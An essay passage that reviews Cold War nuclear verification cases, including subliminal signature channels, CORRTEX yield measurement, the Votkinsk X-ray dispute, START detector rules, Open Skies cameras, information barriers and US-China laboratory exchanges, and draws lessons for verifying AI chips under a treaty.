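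Simmons later explained the idea with a simplified example. A module has two secret keys, A and B, and the host's checking key turns the output of either one back into the same message, so the host sees only the agreed message. The inspector knows both secret keys and can work out which one the module used. If A stands for 0 and B for 1, each message carries one hidden bit.

In this simple version, the hidden bits make messages easier to forge. The module in Simmons's example encrypted a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. A forger who sent a random 64-bit number would have a 1 in 65,536 chance that it decrypted to something ending in 16 zeros. Hiding one bit requires two valid encryptions for each message, which raises the chance to 1 in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would raise it to 1 in 64, which the inspector might find unacceptable.

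Digital signatures removed this drawback. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has an enormous number of valid signatures. Anderson describes a module that tries random numbers until the signature contains the ten secret bits in a position agreed beforehand. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do easily, and the resulting signature passes every test. Simmons found that two signature methods of the early 1980s could carry as much hidden information as open information.

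The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the missile-counting plan, replied that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Anderson's remedy is a signature method without a random number. If each message has only one valid signature, a host that checks the signature also confirms that nobody has used it to send something else. The United States never built the moving-missile system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. Some of the history is doubtful. A reader told ScienceBlogs that, contrary to the story, the arms treaty of the time did not limit Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused them with the later MX missile, but that would not affect the mathematics.

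The flaw matters for attestation because an AI chip's report also ends in a signature. If the signing method used random numbers, a Chinese host could read every field of the report, find only the agreed measurements, and still miss a message hidden in the signature. At ten bits per report, 26 reports would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The experts on the missile plan did not think of this problem. The parties could prevent it by choosing a suitable signing method, but they would have to recognize the problem and do so before the vendor fixed the signing circuit in silicon.

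### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons of TNT. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and the Reagan administration argued that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. From 1983, the administration pressed for measurements close to the explosion, preferably with CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable in a hole near the nuclear device.

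When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from its lower end upward. The instrument repeatedly sends electrical pulses down the cable, and each pulse reflects from where the crushed section begins. The delay before the reflection returns gives the length of cable still intact, just as delay gives distance in a chip location check.

The shrinking length shows how fast the shock is moving. In the same rock, distances and times both grow with the cube root of the explosion's energy. An explosion with eight times the energy therefore takes twice as long to push a comparable shock twice as far. Analysts estimate the yield by comparing the recording with curves for the local rock, so the inspector also needs to know the site's geology.

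In 1987 the two governments agreed to try such measurements at each other's test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each host planned a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The hole for the measuring cable was about 11 metres from the one that held the device.

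In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House concluded that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use. The White House had championed the method for years, so its verdict was predictable. Better evidence that the Soviet Union could accept the method came in June 1990, when it signed a new verification protocol to the treaty that included the cable method.

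Under the protocol, the other side could use cables to measure any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and record it at three designated seismic stations in the host's country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site and take rock samples. The protocol therefore combined the cable measurements the Americans preferred with the seismology the Soviets preferred. According to The Moscow Times (2018), the 1988 results made the extra verification measures possible and allowed the United States to ratify the treaty on 8 December 1990.

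A cable so close to a nuclear weapon could also have picked up signals that revealed details of its design. The protocol therefore let the host install devices to interrupt the cable's signals. Radiation from the explosion arrives almost at once, whereas the shock takes a fraction of a millisecond or more to cross the rock, so the host could block the sensitive part of the recording without losing the part the inspector needed. An AI chip does not allow this separation by time, because it handles secret data and compiles its report during the same period.

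American inspectors never used the new rules in the Soviet Union, whose last nuclear test had taken place in October 1990. The experiment still shows that a host was willing to let a rival place its own instrument a few metres from a nuclear weapon, after a reciprocal trial in which both sides could learn what the equipment recorded. Two countries that wanted to monitor AI could begin in the same way, with a trial at one of each side's less sensitive data centres.

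### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, kept assembling the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles were similar, so inspectors had to make sure nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). American inspectors therefore watched the factory's exits, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

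In 1986, Sandia built a full-scale model of a monitored factory exit in Albuquerque. Infrared beams measured each vehicle's outline, and scales in the road weighed it. Vehicles too small or light to hold a banned missile could leave without stopping. The laboratory also designed a zigzag fence with cameras and an optical fibre that would raise an alarm if cut, and suggested sending the readings by satellite to another building, perhaps in Finland, Switzerland or Moscow. The two governments accepted much less in the INF Treaty. Inspectors patrolled the perimeter on foot, and the monitoring equipment sent no data away from the site.

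The United States supplied CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine, to look inside the railcars. According to an official history of the American inspection agency, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the machine's technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings, and the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment. Soviet officials then had to approve the machine itself and its operating procedures before anyone could use it.

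The two governments' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, from December 1989 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also allowed the host to object to inspection equipment that "can perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements" of the treaty. The host did not have to show that anyone intended to misuse the equipment. The inspectors could explain why they needed it. If the host remained unconvinced, they could not take it to the site, and both sides recorded their views for their governments to review.

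A dispute still arose when CargoScan was almost ready. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about how the system stored images on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together, and whether the X-rays were safe. The American commander at the site, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the recent memorandum already authorised its use. On 1 March the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the factory.

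According to a later section of the same chapter of the official history, the railcar stayed in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, until 9 March. Soviet officials then announced that they would take it away without a scan. Peterson protested, had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the missile's canister for a visual check, which it did. Two more railcars left later that day without passing through CargoScan. US Secretary of State James Baker officially protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

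Experts from the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk working on the procedures and technical problems. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and, according to the American history, did not reduce what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. By the end of March inspectors were scanning railcars. In a retrospective on the episode, Lifflander (2015) calls the missile's departure a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

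It is hard to tell how far the Soviets resisted because they feared the machine and how far because they did not want to show the missile. The dispute was settled quickly, which suggests that at least some of the objections were practical. The concern about tape is understandable, because a stored image could let US analysts study the missile long after the inspector had confirmed its type. The inspectors also had other ways to check a railcar. An AI treaty would need a similar fallback, such as a visit by inspectors, if a data centre's host objected to a chip's attestation report, so that each technical complaint did not become an accusation of cheating.

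### Who may open and operate a radiation detector

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Inspectors sometimes had to confirm that an object in a missile's front section was not a nuclear warhead. They did this with a neutron detector that their own country supplied. START's inspection annexes, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*, set out how the host country could check that the detector was safe.

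Before its first inspection with radiation equipment, the inspecting country had to give the host one example of each item, except the radioactive source used for calibration. The host could examine or buy the items and had 30 days to decide whether to allow that model. The inspecting country could not bring in any more of the equipment until the host gave permission.

Approved sets were stored in tamper-proof containers at the airport where inspectors entered the country. On arrival, inspectors could examine the containers in the host's presence, choose a stored set or an extra one they had brought, and spend up to four hours confirming that it worked. This choice helped protect the inspectors from tampering, because a host that had secretly altered one stored set could not be sure they would pick it. The sample protected the host from risks in the inspector's design.

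The inspectors chose the measuring point, but the host's escort positioned the detector, between seven centimetres and two metres from the object. The escort took two readings in the inspectors' presence, averaged them and rounded the result up to a whole number. If this number was no higher than a comparison number calculated beforehand, the object counted as non-nuclear. If it was higher, the inspectors recorded this in their report. The procedure revealed hardly anything beyond whether the object passed.

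This worked partly because the inspectors were measuring only objects that were supposed to contain no nuclear material. A detailed measurement of a real warhead could reveal its design, so later projects developed information barriers that show only an agreed result. Monitoring AI chips is closer to measuring a real warhead, because the chips contain models and data that the host wants to keep secret.

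START had similar rules for other equipment. The inspecting country sent an inventory of the equipment for monitored factories at least ten days in advance, and the two sides checked the cargo and signed a joint list. If the host concluded that an item could do something unconnected with monitoring, the host could impound it immediately, even after installation. The governments could then discuss the matter through diplomatic channels, but nobody used the item in the meantime. At some sites inspectors also had a portable fax machine, and the host could read each page before the inspectors sent it.

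In some cases the host supplied the instrument, such as the satellite navigation receivers that inspectors used to confirm they had reached the right silo. The inspectors tested two receivers at their point of entry. The escort then put both into a case, which the inspectors sealed and the escort carried. Because the inspectors knew where they were during the test, they could have noticed a false reading fairly easily, so they had less need to bring their own device.

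New START, which took effect in 2011, kept the use of radiation detectors to confirm that objects were non-nuclear and the host's right to examine inspection equipment. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty. They paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The detectors were still as trustworthy as before, but the political relationship that supported their use had broken down.

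### Missiles that each side numbered itself

Inspectors also needed to track mobile missiles. Satellites could count fixed silos, but a missile on a truck might move before the count was finished. In 1989 Sandia was developing tags that American inspectors could fix to permitted Soviet missiles. One was a clear plastic paint containing tiny crystals. The crystals would settle at random angles and reflect light in a pattern that nobody could realistically copy, so inspectors could photograph the pattern and compare it on later visits. Another was a small electronic chip that would identify itself when an inspector sent it a signal, possibly through the wall of a missile canister.

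START adopted a simpler system. Under the annexes reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each country used "its own technology" to put a unique production number on every missile for a mobile launcher, then told the other side the numbers. Inspectors could read them at missile bases and during other inspections. At a monitored factory, the host announced each new missile's number before the missile left the gate. New START extended such identifiers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered.

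Each country numbered and declared its own missiles, much as countries could label and declare their own chips in a registry. The inspector did not have to trust the label as proof of a missile's origin, and the host did not have to install a rival's transmitter on its weapons. A missile whose number was missing from the list, or two missiles with the same number, would have been evidence of cheating. Restrictions on moving missiles before an inspection made it harder to transfer a number from one missile to another.

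A registry could similarly begin with serial numbers that China applied to its own servers, without depending on secret keys from NVIDIA. But inspectors would find the registry much harder to check than missile labels. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world has millions of AI chips. Chips, unlike missiles, are also small enough to hide in a suitcase or move between buildings unnoticed, so a host could more easily put the same label on several machines and show them at different times. Inspectors would need seals or frequent random visits to make host-applied labels as useful as they were on missiles.

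### Certifying cameras under Open Skies

Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, members flew over one another's territory with cameras. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. A country could build its own aircraft and choose its own equipment, but could use a sensor only after giving other members the chance to examine it.

The examiners inspected the aircraft on the ground and flew it over test patterns. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. A camera captures finer detail at lower altitude, so the tests established the minimum altitude at which it stayed within the limit. The host could inspect the aircraft again before each mission and put its own people on board. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, so the host could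 see what the inspector had learned.

This system came under strain when members moved from film to digital cameras. The resolution of a film image depends mainly on the lens, the film and the altitude. A digital camera adds software, which may sharpen images or change after the examiners leave. American military and intelligence officials had worried for years about Russia's digital equipment.

In September 2018, experts from more than 20 countries examined Russia's new Tu-214ON aircraft, which carried digital sensors. The American delegation initially refused to sign the certification, and Russian officials complained that it had given no technical reason. The United States approved the aircraft later that month. The examination gave the other governments a common technical basis for a decision, but the American government could still reject the result.

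The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The United States had complained mainly about Russian limits on flights near Kaliningrad and the border with Georgia, and about possible military uses of the images. So even when an instrument meets every agreed specification, the parties can still dispute where the inspector may use it or what happens to the data.

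### Why these hosts agreed and how an AI chip differs

Reciprocity gave the hosts a reason to accept the risk. Soviet officials who allowed Americans at Votkinsk could send their own inspectors to Magna, and Russia's refusal of inspections in 2022 shows how sensitive a host can be to losing such access. If both countries used NVIDIA's attestation system, an American company would hold the keys in both, so the arrangement would be reciprocal only in appearance. A closer parallel would let China install its own device in American data centres, subject to the same examination that China applied to American devices.

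The host could also understand the physical principle behind the instrument. Soviet engineers knew how a shock wave crushes a cable, and both sides could test a neutron detector against a known source. Even a simple detector had electronics that could hide a transmitter, but there was less to examine, and experts could recognise a component with no obvious purpose. A chip's measurement of its own software offers less reassurance, because the host has to trust a circuit among billions of transistors to calculate it.

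START's rule about impounding equipment would be especially awkward to apply to an AI chip. A neutron detector that can do unrelated things is suspect, and a Soviet escort could impound one without closing the missile base. An AI chip, however, is valuable because it can run many different programs. If the reporting function is part of the chip, a Chinese data centre that impounds it also loses the chip's computing power, so the host would be under strong pressure to keep using equipment it distrusted.

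Duplicate sets also worked better for equipment that stayed the same. Host countries under START could study one detector for a month and expect others of the same model to be similar. The sets spent most of their time in tamper-proof containers and came out only when people from both countries were present. AI chips, however, run day and night, usually for years, and firmware updates could soon make an examined sample out of date.

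START's control over the instrument's output could be easier to reproduce. A Chinese operator could collect, check and forward each attestation report, much as the START escort took the readings, so the chip would have no direct connection to the inspector. The parties could fix the report's length, use a signature method that allows only one valid signature per report, and send reports at set times so that the chip could not signal through delays. These measures would limit what a chip could tell the inspector through the agreed link. They would not stop the chip from switching itself off, whereas an ordinary neutron detector could not disable a missile.

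A device outside the chip fits the Cold War pattern more closely. The host can disconnect it, study a duplicate and control its output without replacing the data centre's main equipment. This is true of an electricity meter and, with more complications, of a network tap that copies traffic for checking. The device would probably reveal less about a computation than a trustworthy report from inside the chip, but START's inspectors also settled for answers to narrow questions.

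China was not a party to the INF Treaty, START or Open Skies, so it has not spent decades hosting American inspectors or inspecting American sites. It does host stations in the international test ban network, but Chinese institutions run them and the data goes to an international organisation, not only to Washington. The Soviet Union and the United States still argued about a tape recorder at Votkinsk, even though they had negotiated over nuclear weapons for nearly 20 years before inspectors arrived there.

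## Jointly designed verification equipment in nuclear arms control

START's inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that certain objects were not warheads. Under a treaty that limited warheads, inspectors would instead have to confirm that an object a state was about to dismantle really was one. But the radiation from a warhead reveals the amount and arrangement of its plutonium or uranium, which nuclear powers keep secret. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have tried to build equipment that could identify a warhead without revealing these details. Some of them worked with foreign partners, since a device that either side built alone seemed unlikely to satisfy the other.

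### How an information barrier works

Arms control specialists call this equipment an information barrier. A detector measures the secret object in full, and a sealed processor shows only whether the object passed. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) distinguishes designs that check agreed properties, called attributes, from designs that compare the object with a reference weapon.

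To check attributes, the two sides first agree on what a real weapon component should contain, such as plutonium above a minimum mass. The host then brings the component into the room in a closed container. A gamma-ray detector records how many rays arrive at each energy. Each plutonium isotope emits rays at its own energies, so this spectrum reveals the proportions of the isotopes. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive almost together. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of these bursts indicates the mass of plutonium-240. The processor can then calculate the total:

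total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ fraction of plutonium-240

If the neutrons indicated 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays showed that this isotope made up 6 percent of the plutonium, the component would contain 2 kilograms of plutonium. The processor compares this mass with the agreed minimum, shows the inspector only a green or red light, and erases the measurements.

Other parts protect the data before it reaches the light. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces an American design in which the results pass through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre, to a simplified display. A "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the enclosure.

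The alternative is to compare the object's spectrum with a template, a stored measurement of a weapon that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might choose that weapon at random from a deployed missile. Template devices can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but they must store the secret template between inspections. Glaser, Barak and colleagues write in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the best-known device, Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), reduces each spectrum to 16 numbers. The United States has used an earlier version of TRIS since 1994 to identify plutonium components at Pantex, its weapons plant in Texas. The measurement method therefore has a long record, but only among users who work for the same government.

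### What each side fears from the processor

The host worries that the processor might store or transmit its measurements, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch might turn the light green. Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser points out that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants one (Princeton Engineering, 2019). In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States saw a green light instead of the classified components. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to a version of the Princeton Engineering article republished by the Lifeboat Foundation.

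*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* gives an example of how a host could cheat with equipment the inspector supplied. The two sides have agreed to measure warheads on a Friday between 2 and 3 p.m. While the host has the device for certification, it alters a common software library so that, during that hour only, the device counts about 10 percent of the gamma rays twice. The host can then remove 10 percent of the gamma-emitting material from each warhead and still pass. Comparing a hash of the main program with the original would not reveal the tampering, because the host has not changed that program.

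The researchers suggest running the device through a secret series of random settings, including false times and dates, before the host receives it and again after the host gives it up. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with the device. In trials with a radioactive caesium source, this method detected both kinds of tampering they tried. However, it helps only the inspector, because it reveals changes to the device but not what the device originally contained, which is the host's concern.

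Opening the device would help both sides, but an inspector may want to examine it after the measurement, when the host has most reason to fear that a secret is still in its memory. Kütt and Glaser write that a barrier succeeds only if the host does not object to measurements of classified objects and the inspector has high confidence in the result. They conclude that after 30 years of research, no project had met both conditions at once.

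### The Trilateral Initiative and the AVNG

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could check plutonium the two states had released from their weapons programmes. Some of this plutonium was still in a classified form. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, and the agency's inspectors come from many countries. According to JAEA (2016), the initiative's methods were therefore designed to protect classified information from the inspectors as well as to inform them.

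The partners settled on three attributes, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. Weapon-grade plutonium contains at least 93 percent plutonium-239. American researchers built a device to support the work that measured six attributes. It used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results, so an inspector would have had to authenticate all five.

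Russia's weapons laboratory in Sarov built another device, the AVNG (attribute verification by neutron and gamma-ray assay), with American support. Building it in Russia made sense for use on Russian plutonium, because the host could more easily certify equipment from its own laboratory. But this also made the device harder for everyone else to authenticate, and a power meter supplied by the host would pose a similar problem.

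The partners produced a workable method and a draft model agreement, but Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that none of them had yet made a legal commitment. The American and Russian ministers responsible for atomic energy met the head of the IAEA in Vienna in September 2001 to review progress (IAEA, 2001). The initiative ended in 2002 as political priorities changed in both countries. The scientists kept working on the AVNG, which was meant for the initiative, and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The IAEA never used it to verify weapon plutonium under an agreement.

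In a smaller project, specialists at VNIITF, Russia's weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, evaluated a "trusted processor" that Sandia had developed for information barriers. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper by VNIITF staff and a Sandia engineer, reports that VNIITF then used this experience to develop its own processor. It did so even though the Americans had been open enough for the Russians to learn from theirs. VNIITF may simply have preferred its own design or wanted the work.

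China made a similar choice when it replaced the Trusted Platform Module with its own version. Two parties that each insist on their own components can sometimes use both. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for exchanging warhead declarations that combines hash functions from the American and Russian standards. If someone found a weakness in one, the other would still protect the declaration, so neither country would have to rely on its rival's cryptography alone. Combining two hash functions is much easier than combining two detectors, because software can run both on the same data and check that both results match.

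### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. According to Kütt and Glaser, this was the first such project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without them. Norway could not lawfully receive weapon secrets, so the partners' first device detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapon material. The UK government says this substitute let the team explore every technical problem freely.

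The partners tried the approach in an exercise in Norway in 2009, with their real roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and British participants played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. British weapons specialists had to rely on a result from an object whose details were kept secret from them, while the Norwegians had to protect those details.

A second prototype was closer to what a real inspection would need because it could determine the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample. Its custom-made modules used commercially available parts, and a simple 8-bit microcontroller processed the data. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams, so anyone could look for a hidden function in the design. An inspector would still have needed to confirm that the microcontroller in the finished device contained nothing beyond the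 published design.

Britain and Norway also studied the people who would use such equipment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (NPT Review Conference, 2015) reports six student exercises, held with King's College London, on what builds confidence in an inspection. The students came from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. Such exercises can expose a confusing procedure, but students have no national secrets at stake. Britain and Norway are also military allies, so their success in working together is weak evidence that the United States and China could do the same.

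### Old processors and simple circuits

The builders of information barriers generally agreed that simple equipment would be easier to trust, but Kütt and Glaser compared the builders' prototypes and found that most relied on fairly complex hardware or software.

| Device | Builder | Electronics that processed the data |
|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB, for the Trilateral Initiative | US researchers | Five computers, with Intel 386 and 486 processors |
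| NG-AMS, a later version | US researchers | One Windows XP computer and an 8-bit microcontroller |
| TRIS | Sandia | Two computers with 586-class processors |
| UK-Norway device | UK and Norway | One 8-bit microcontroller at 16 MHz |
| IBX | Princeton | One 866 MHz chip running Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton | One 6502 processor at 1 MHz |

For the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed and mapped the whole circuit, and one project built a working copy from separate transistors. The processor's age also provides assurance, because its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody would propose for decades. Its small capacity would also make a hidden program difficult to fit in.

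In the test, a cobalt source represented a genuine weapon, and the same source with a little caesium represented a fake. The program divided each gamma spectrum into 12 energy bands and compared the counts in each band, *M*, with those in the template, *T*:

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

A perfect match would score zero, and larger differences raise the score. Kütt and Glaser measured each source 150 times and found that the two groups' scores were clearly separated. They set the pass mark at 100 for the test, but in practice the parties would have to negotiate it. A stricter mark catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine weapons. At the radiation level they expect in an inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes.

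A company still makes the 6502, which makes the processor's age less reassuring. A suspicious party would have to confirm that a chip was old or examine its circuit, and Kütt and Glaser propose to study both methods. They also had to add two cards of their own to the Apple. One contains a converter chip that handles every pulse from the detector, and the processor's age does not show that this chip can be trusted. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes getting the hardware and its built-in software from different sources.

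The age argument does not work for AI chips, because data centres want the newest ones, whose designers already know that governments may want to monitor them. The argument could work for a separate measuring device with a simple task, such as the electricity meter.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and then has to hide it, so other researchers have looked for measurements that never record the secret in readable form. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

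Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, demonstrated such a comparison using neutrons and detectors that contain no electronics. The detectors hold tiny droplets of liquid in a gel. A neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble, which stays in place for someone to count.

Suppose that a genuine warhead in a neutron beam would produce *T* bubbles in a certain detector. The host knows *T* but wants to keep it secret, so it exposes the detector to neutrons beforehand until it contains *N* − *T* bubbles. A genuine warhead then adds the missing ones:

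(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*

The host does the same for every detector, with a different *T* for each position but the same *N*. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector finds about *N* bubbles everywhere and learns nothing about its shape. If the object absorbs more or fewer neutrons somewhere than a genuine warhead would, the total there differs from *N*. Because the counts vary by chance, the starting bubbles need the same kind of random variation, or the inspector could estimate *T* from how much the totals fluctuated.

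The host could still cheat by preparing the detectors for a fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference weapon and which on the object under inspection. If the host has matched one set to a fake, the inspector has a one in two chance of exposing it. The chance that a fake escapes detection in ten rounds, each with new detectors, is (1/2)^10, or less than one in 1,000.

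Such a test shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a reference weapon known to be real. If the host accidentally placed a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the totals would no longer be equal, and the pattern might reveal part of the warhead's design.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different method that checks an object's shape and isotopes and encrypts the information physically. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) used the fact that each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The host puts a foil of secret composition in the neutron beam with the weapon. The inspector can compare two weapons behind the same foil but cannot separate the weapon's effect on the beam from the foil's.

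These neutron-beam experiments still relied on digital electronics to record the data. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the electronics with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit has no software and selects neutron energies by arrival time, since slower neutrons reach the detector later. It counts neutrons in two short periods, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies it does not, and blocks everything else. The uncensored signal passes through only 15 of the parts, which the host could examine most carefully.

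The team tested highly enriched uranium as the genuine material and depleted uranium as the fake. The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for the genuine material and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of about six times the statistical uncertainty. But the test objects were much simpler than a warhead, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or fakes with a different shape. It also warns that someone could tamper with an analogue part, and that inspectors would still have to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply.

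Kowitt and colleagues recommend a version of "cut and choose" for this problem, in which the host takes apart all but two of the inspector's *n* copies and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the risk of an undetected substitution at 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent with ten copies. That is the chance that both altered copies survive if the inspector altered exactly two. A single altered copy would have a 2 ÷ *n* chance of surviving, or 20 percent with ten copies, and one might be enough to steal a secret. The host would therefore want many more than ten copies, which is practical for cheap circuits but not for AI chips.

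### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists have also worked together on arms control technology, although they did not build an information barrier. In the 1990s, Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, led an effort to connect the two countries' laboratories. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) lists the participants as three American weapons laboratories, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology.

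The U.S.-China laboratory exchanges ran from 1995 to 1998. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) lists lasting professional relationships among the exchanges' aims and notes that the Chinese institutes had much less technical experience of arms control than their American counterparts. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. This equipment would help China prevent theft from its own facilities but would not report to American inspectors, so China's willingness to use it is weak evidence that China would accept a foreign verification device.

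In the same month, the US House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate American help for Chinese missiles. Its investigation spread to the weapons laboratories, and in 1999 the committee alleged that China had used the exchanges to steal classified weapons information. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the programme ended in the aftermath.

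Both the allegation and the response came from interested parties. China denied stealing any nuclear secrets, and the Arms Control Association reports that some members of the Cox Committee criticised its report. Di Capua, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the beginning. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published his defence in *The Cox Committee Report*, alongside other critiques of the committee's evidence.

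The Americans had learned military secrets too. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that China let staff from an American weapons laboratory and the Department of Energy visit nearly all its nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. Information they gathered there about the depth and geology of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely. This was not theft, because China had invited the visitors, but a Chinese official could reasonably cite it as a reason for caution. Joint work on AI chips would carry the same risk of revealing secrets.

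Some cooperation resumed through civilian agencies. In 2005 the two countries held another demonstration in Beijing, for which they jointly evaluated the security of two facilities and installed a test field for outdoor sensors. But in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratory exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive subjects.

### Test ban monitoring stations in China

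China has accepted monitoring equipment on its territory under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996. It hosts 11 stations and a laboratory in the international network. The stations use seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors and equipment that samples the air for radioactive particles. The treaty's organisation sets the technical requirements and certifies each station. All member states can obtain the data, so China can see recordings from stations in the United States.

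Even with these advantages, progress was slow. The organisation certified the first Chinese station at the end of 2016, 20 years after China signed, and had certified five by early 2018. Data from these five then stopped arriving and did not resume until August 2019. In 2020, the US State Department cited the interruption among its concerns about Chinese nuclear testing. The organisation attributed it to negotiations over contracts for running the stations.

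Of these cases, the network is the best evidence that China will host equipment it did not design alone. It is a limited precedent for AI because a seismometer does not process the host's secrets. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has not entered into force.

### Trust in the device and trust between the people

People who work on AI verification have drawn a pessimistic lesson from these projects. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, states that 30 years of effort failed to produce mutually trusted electronics for anything beyond extremely simple chips. It quotes an unnamed review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The review may be the survey of information barriers by Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms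 Control and Disarmament*, or its 2015 journal version, which Kowitt and colleagues cite when they write that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors.

Kütt and Glaser reached much the same conclusion after comparing prototypes, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* calls authentication an open problem in arms control. All of these researchers were proposing alternatives, so they had some reason to stress the failures of existing equipment. But *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written from the viewpoint of people who test security systems for weaknesses, also warns that information barriers could create a false sense of security.

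Joint design has therefore not yet produced a complex electronic device that rival states trust with real warheads. It did help specialists understand each other's equipment and objections, and encouraged them to simplify the devices. Going from five computers to a circuit without software is progress, although small academic and laboratory teams made the most radical simplifications, not rival governments working together.

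Joint projects did more to build trust between the people involved. American and Russian weapons scientists had measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and they were still writing papers together and finishing the AVNG after the Trilateral Initiative ended. These relationships survived one loss of political support, but they could not replace that support. The exchanges with China were newer, and an accusation in Washington was enough to end them.

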